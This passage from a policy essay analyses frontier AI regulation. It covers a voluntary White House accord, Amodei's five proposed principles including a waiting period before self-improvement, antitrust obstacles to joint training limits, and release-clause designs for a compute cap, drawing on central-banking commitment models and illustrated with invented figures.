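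The accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force and sets no penalties, though the signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law later. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can still decide how much oversight they will have.

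Gan argues that even perfect audits would not slow the race. In Gan's model, developers race because they gain from arriving early, and the accord doesn't change that gain. Audits might still make companies do more safety research. If every developer raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. The drop would be limited because developers would respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability would be about 4 percent.

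Making the four layers compulsory would not solve this problem, because each company would still choose its own speed. In Gan's model, the race slows only if there is a common rule or if every developer publishes its capability findings at once, so that nobody can get ahead. Real companies publish late and keep some of their work private, and foreign rivals would read the findings too.

Gan's result depends on the model's assumptions about competition, and the model doesn't measure how well audits work. An auditor who found something alarming might persuade a board to stop. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish what auditors find, so outsiders might never learn if a board ignored a warning.

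### Amodei's five principles

Amodei went beyond the accord two months later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposed five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives a full account of them:

1. A company must assess the risks whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before release, and must report serious incidents.
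2. Government agencies or licensed private testers must test the models. Regulators may block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company must admit outside evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's, as banks do with their supervisors.
4. A company must wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before it uses a much more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency may lengthen the wait, and safety work is exempt.
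5. An agency sets capability thresholds, and it may block the training or use of a model that passes one without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. If Larch finished a much more capable model every four months, a 90-day wait would leave each model only about one month to help with capability research before its successor was ready, and a 60-day wait would leave about two. But Larch might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counted as "much more capable" on its own. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). With releases that frequent, a regulator would have to decide which earlier model to compare each new one with.

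The fifth principle is the closest to a legally binding capability limit. Amodei prefers it to a cap on compute but proposes no values for the thresholds, so its effect would depend almost entirely on the agency that set them. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Amodei describes Anthropic's own delays as experiments, not permanent commitments. Unless a law required the delays, Anthropic could therefore end them without breaking its word.

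### The case for law, and three objections

Amodei's main argument for a law is that a single company that backs out of a voluntary promise can endanger everyone. Airlines and drug companies must follow safety rules, and Amodei thinks frontier AI developers should have to as well. Unlike even a sincere promise, a law also restrains rivals, which reduces what a developer can gain by breaking the limit, and the developer's board cannot amend it.

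Common Dreams adds that nobody could pay compensation for an enormous catastrophe, so the law would have to prevent the dangerous activity. Amodei wants to keep liability as well, so that a company that followed the new rules but failed to take reasonable care could still lose in court.

**China.** Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) objects that the law would restrain only American companies, while Chinese developers released new flagship models nearly every month in 2026. President Trump has also argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China could catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei replies that the United States can protect its lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres and stopping distillation.

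This reply works well for a short limit. Amodei himself estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A single 90-day wait fits within that lead. Repeated waits might use it up, although a developer could continue its research with older models while it waits. A strict limit lasting several years would need either Chinese cooperation or much more effective export controls.

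**Regulatory capture.** Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules only rich laboratories can afford to follow would let those laboratories write the rules and keep others out. Hot Air objects that the auditors are too close to Anthropic, personally and financially. It also objects that Anthropic's draft legislation would cover models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, by its estimate about 1 percent of the compute used for today's frontier models.

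The complaint about the threshold is rather weak. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, IT之家 reported. That is well below the 10²⁷ that Hot Air assumes, so a higher threshold could miss frontier models. Anthropic's June framework would also have covered only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That would exclude most small companies.

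The complaint about auditors deserves more attention, even though Hot Air doesn't show that personal ties have changed any auditor's findings. Few people outside the laboratories can do this work, and many of them know each other. A government could choose the evaluators itself, pay them from a levy on all frontier companies, and bar them from working for those companies for some years afterwards, although the bar would put off some of the best candidates.

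**Abuse by government.** Le Pogam also points out that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. An administration might block a company's model to punish the company or help a competitor. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed limiting the blocking power to four risks (cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that speeds up the others), with protection against political favouritism. The November proposal requires a defined administrative procedure, but it also lets the agency block models that present no imminent danger, so officials would have more discretion than under the June version.

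Officials already interfere without such a procedure, which is the best answer to this objection. Anthropic and OpenAI had to negotiate privately to get out of the June restrictions. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. A law would not prevent all abuse of the power, but it could make abuse harder to hide by requiring written reasons, a deadline for each decision and quick access to a court.

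Other critics think the proposal is too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports. thezvi supports most of the principles but doubts that the risk reports and audits would have much force, because a company could satisfy the wording of the rules without becoming any safer.

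### Whether competitors may agree on a joint limit

Without a law, developers might try to restrain each other by agreement. Each may lawfully decide on its own to stop, and they may campaign together for legislation, but an agreement among competitors to stop is legally much riskier. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts condemn some kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output, without considering the reasons for them. A promise by three laboratories not to train larger models could look like an agreement to restrict output or delay innovation.

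Two antitrust cases show the difficulty of agreeing on a joint limit. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American car makers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the claim that competition itself was dangerous. Developers who defended a joint limit by saying that racing is dangerous would be making almost the same claim.

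Agreements on technical standards have a better chance of surviving antitrust review. Gan notes that the Justice Department judges qualifying joint ventures and standards work under a "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its damage to competition. A shared test for dangerous capabilities would probably pass, but a shared ceiling on training might not, because it directly controls what each company may develop. Even the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns, since its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

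The companies know that antitrust law is an obstacle. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called some useful kinds of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes both legislation and regulatory guidance. Guidance would be quicker, but it wouldn't fully protect the companies, because a private plaintiff can sue for three times its losses even if the Justice Department has promised not to bring a case.

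An antitrust safe harbour protects companies from suits if they meet certain conditions. The Defense Production Act already has a similar provision, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

A safe harbour for AI limits would have to protect against private and state lawsuits as well as federal ones. It should cover limits on training and the use of models for research, but not prices, wages or the division of customers. Any developer should be able to join on the same terms. The companies should send their compute records to an independent body, because competitors might use each other's records to coordinate prices. The government should approve the agreement, attend the meetings and publish the terms. The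 protection should end after a year or two unless the government renews it.

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, opposes this kind of special treatment. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she complains that companies warning of mass destruction have asked for immunity from collusion law, a regulator of their own and an end to state laws. The danger is real, because a joint limit might protect the leading companies' profits as well as the public. A statute that imposed the same limit directly would avoid the problem, since the companies would not have to agree on anything. A safe harbour therefore seems better treated as a temporary measure until Congress passes such a law.

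### Why a limit needs a release clause

A limit that nobody can change may turn out to be wrong. Better algorithms may make 10²⁸ FLOP far too generous, or a breakthrough in safety may make the limit pointless. But if Larch can change the limit whenever it likes, others have little reason to trust its promise. Central banks have the same problem with inflation, and two economists worked out influential answers to it.

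Kenneth Rogoff, in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), began with a government that is tempted to create surprise inflation in order to raise employment. People expect this, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Rogoff's answer was to hand the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In a simple version of the model, let k be how far above its normal level the government would like output to be, and let a be the weight that the banker puts on avoiding inflation. Then

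**average inflation = k/a**

**share of an economic shock that the banker offsets = 1/(1 + a)**

With k = 2 and a = 1, inflation averages 2 percent and the banker offsets half of each shock. Raising a to 4 cuts average inflation to 0.5 percent, but the banker then offsets only a fifth of each shock. An infinitely strict banker would end inflation and do nothing about a recession. Rogoff concluded that the banker should be stricter than the public, but not infinitely strict.

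Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) added an escape by letting the government overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. After a small shock, overruling isn't worth the penalty, so the banker's decision stands. After a very large shock, the government would accept the penalty, and the banker foresees this and gives way just enough to avoid being overruled. The government therefore gets help in an emergency without having to overrule the banker, and people still trust the banker in ordinary times.

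Applying these ideas to an AI limit is an inference. The assessor who decides whether to relax Larch's limit corresponds to the central banker, and the temptation to train a larger model corresponds to the temptation to inflate.

### Four release terms for one limit

Suppose Larch has promised to carry out no training run above 10²⁸ FLOP for 18 months. After 12 months it would like to relax the limit. One of three situations has arisen, with these invented probabilities and values:

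| Situation | Probability | Larch's gain from relaxing | Expected harm to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial pressure | 60% | $20 billion | $50 billion |
| Researchers have solved the safety problem early | 25% | $40 billion | $5 billion |
| A rival is close behind | 15% | $80 billion | $200 billion |

Relaxing the limit is right only in the second situation. The next table shows the average benefit or loss to everybody, including Larch, compared with keeping the limit until month 18. Any fee Larch pays cancels out, because somebody else receives it.

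| Release term | Average result |
|---|---|
| Larch decides alone | Loss of $27 billion |
| Paid exit for $30 billion | Loss of $9 billion |
| Six months' notice, during which holders block two thirds of harmful changes | Loss of $3 billion |
| Fixed term with no exit | Zero |
| Outside approval, with one decision in ten wrong | Gain of $4 billion |
| Outside approval and a $30 billion fee | Gain of $6 billion |

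A fixed term is simple and leaves nothing to argue about until it ends, but in this example it prevents the useful change as well as the harmful ones. The limit also lapses in month 18 whether or not Larch's models are safe. Choosing the length is hard. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Utah legislator Doug Fiefia on a bill that would suspend state AI rules for three years: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." A short term that continues automatically unless an assessor ends it would be safer than a long one that expires.

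**Paid exits** work worse than Lohmann's model might suggest, because the government that pays to overrule the banker in that model cares about the whole country, whereas Larch cares mainly about itself. Larch pays the $30 billion when the safety problem has been solved, but also when a rival is close behind, which is when relaxing does the most harm. No single fee would avoid this. A fee below $40 billion lets Larch leave in both situations, and a fee above $40 billion stops it from leaving even when the safety problem has been solved. A fee equal to the harm would give the right result, but someone independent would first have to estimate the harm.

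A notice period helps only if somebody uses it. In the example, holders would have to block about three quarters of the harmful changes for notice to be better than a fixed term, even ignoring the harm from delaying useful changes. SB 53 is weaker than a notice period because it lets the developer explain a change after making it. Notice also gives rivals and staff time to act before a change takes effect, which can set off a rush to abandon the limit.

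Outside approval does best here unless the assessor is wrong more than about one time in five, in which case a fixed term does better. Adding the fee improves the result because Larch no longer applies to relax the limit under ordinary commercial pressure, so the assessor has fewer chances to make a mistake.

Rogoff's argument helps with choosing the assessor. Suppose political and commercial pressure makes any assessor count only a third of the harm. An assessor who started with the public's priorities would then approve all three requests. One who cared three times as much as the public about harm would decide correctly, but one who cared thirty times as much would refuse even after researchers had solved the safety problem.

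Lohmann's escape could correct an assessor who was too strict. The government might be allowed to overrule a refusal, but only if it published its reasons and won a vote in both houses of Congress. Similarly, New Zealand's 1989 central bank law let the government replace the bank's inflation goal for up to a year, but only by a public order presented to Parliament. The escape works if the government takes the harm seriously. A government that cared only about staying ahead of China might overrule the assessor at the worst time, so the procedure would have to be demanding.

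The release clause also has to specify what the assessor should look for. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a checkpoint system, suggested by Amodei, in which a model that reaches a capability threshold can advance only with evidence of particular safety properties. This is a better condition for relaxing the limit than the loss of a lead, because it depends on safety. The clause could let Larch apply for a change when a rival catches up, without making the change automatic. Larch should be able to tighten the limit at any time without approval.

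A developer could accept most of these terms by contract and back them with money, such as a bond. But the parties to a contract can amend it, so a statute would be firmer. California could put some of the terms into law by amending SB 53 to require 90 days' notice and an independent assessor's approval before a developer weakens a published limit. The maximum fine would also have to rise, because at $1 million per violation Larch could afford to ignore the assessor.
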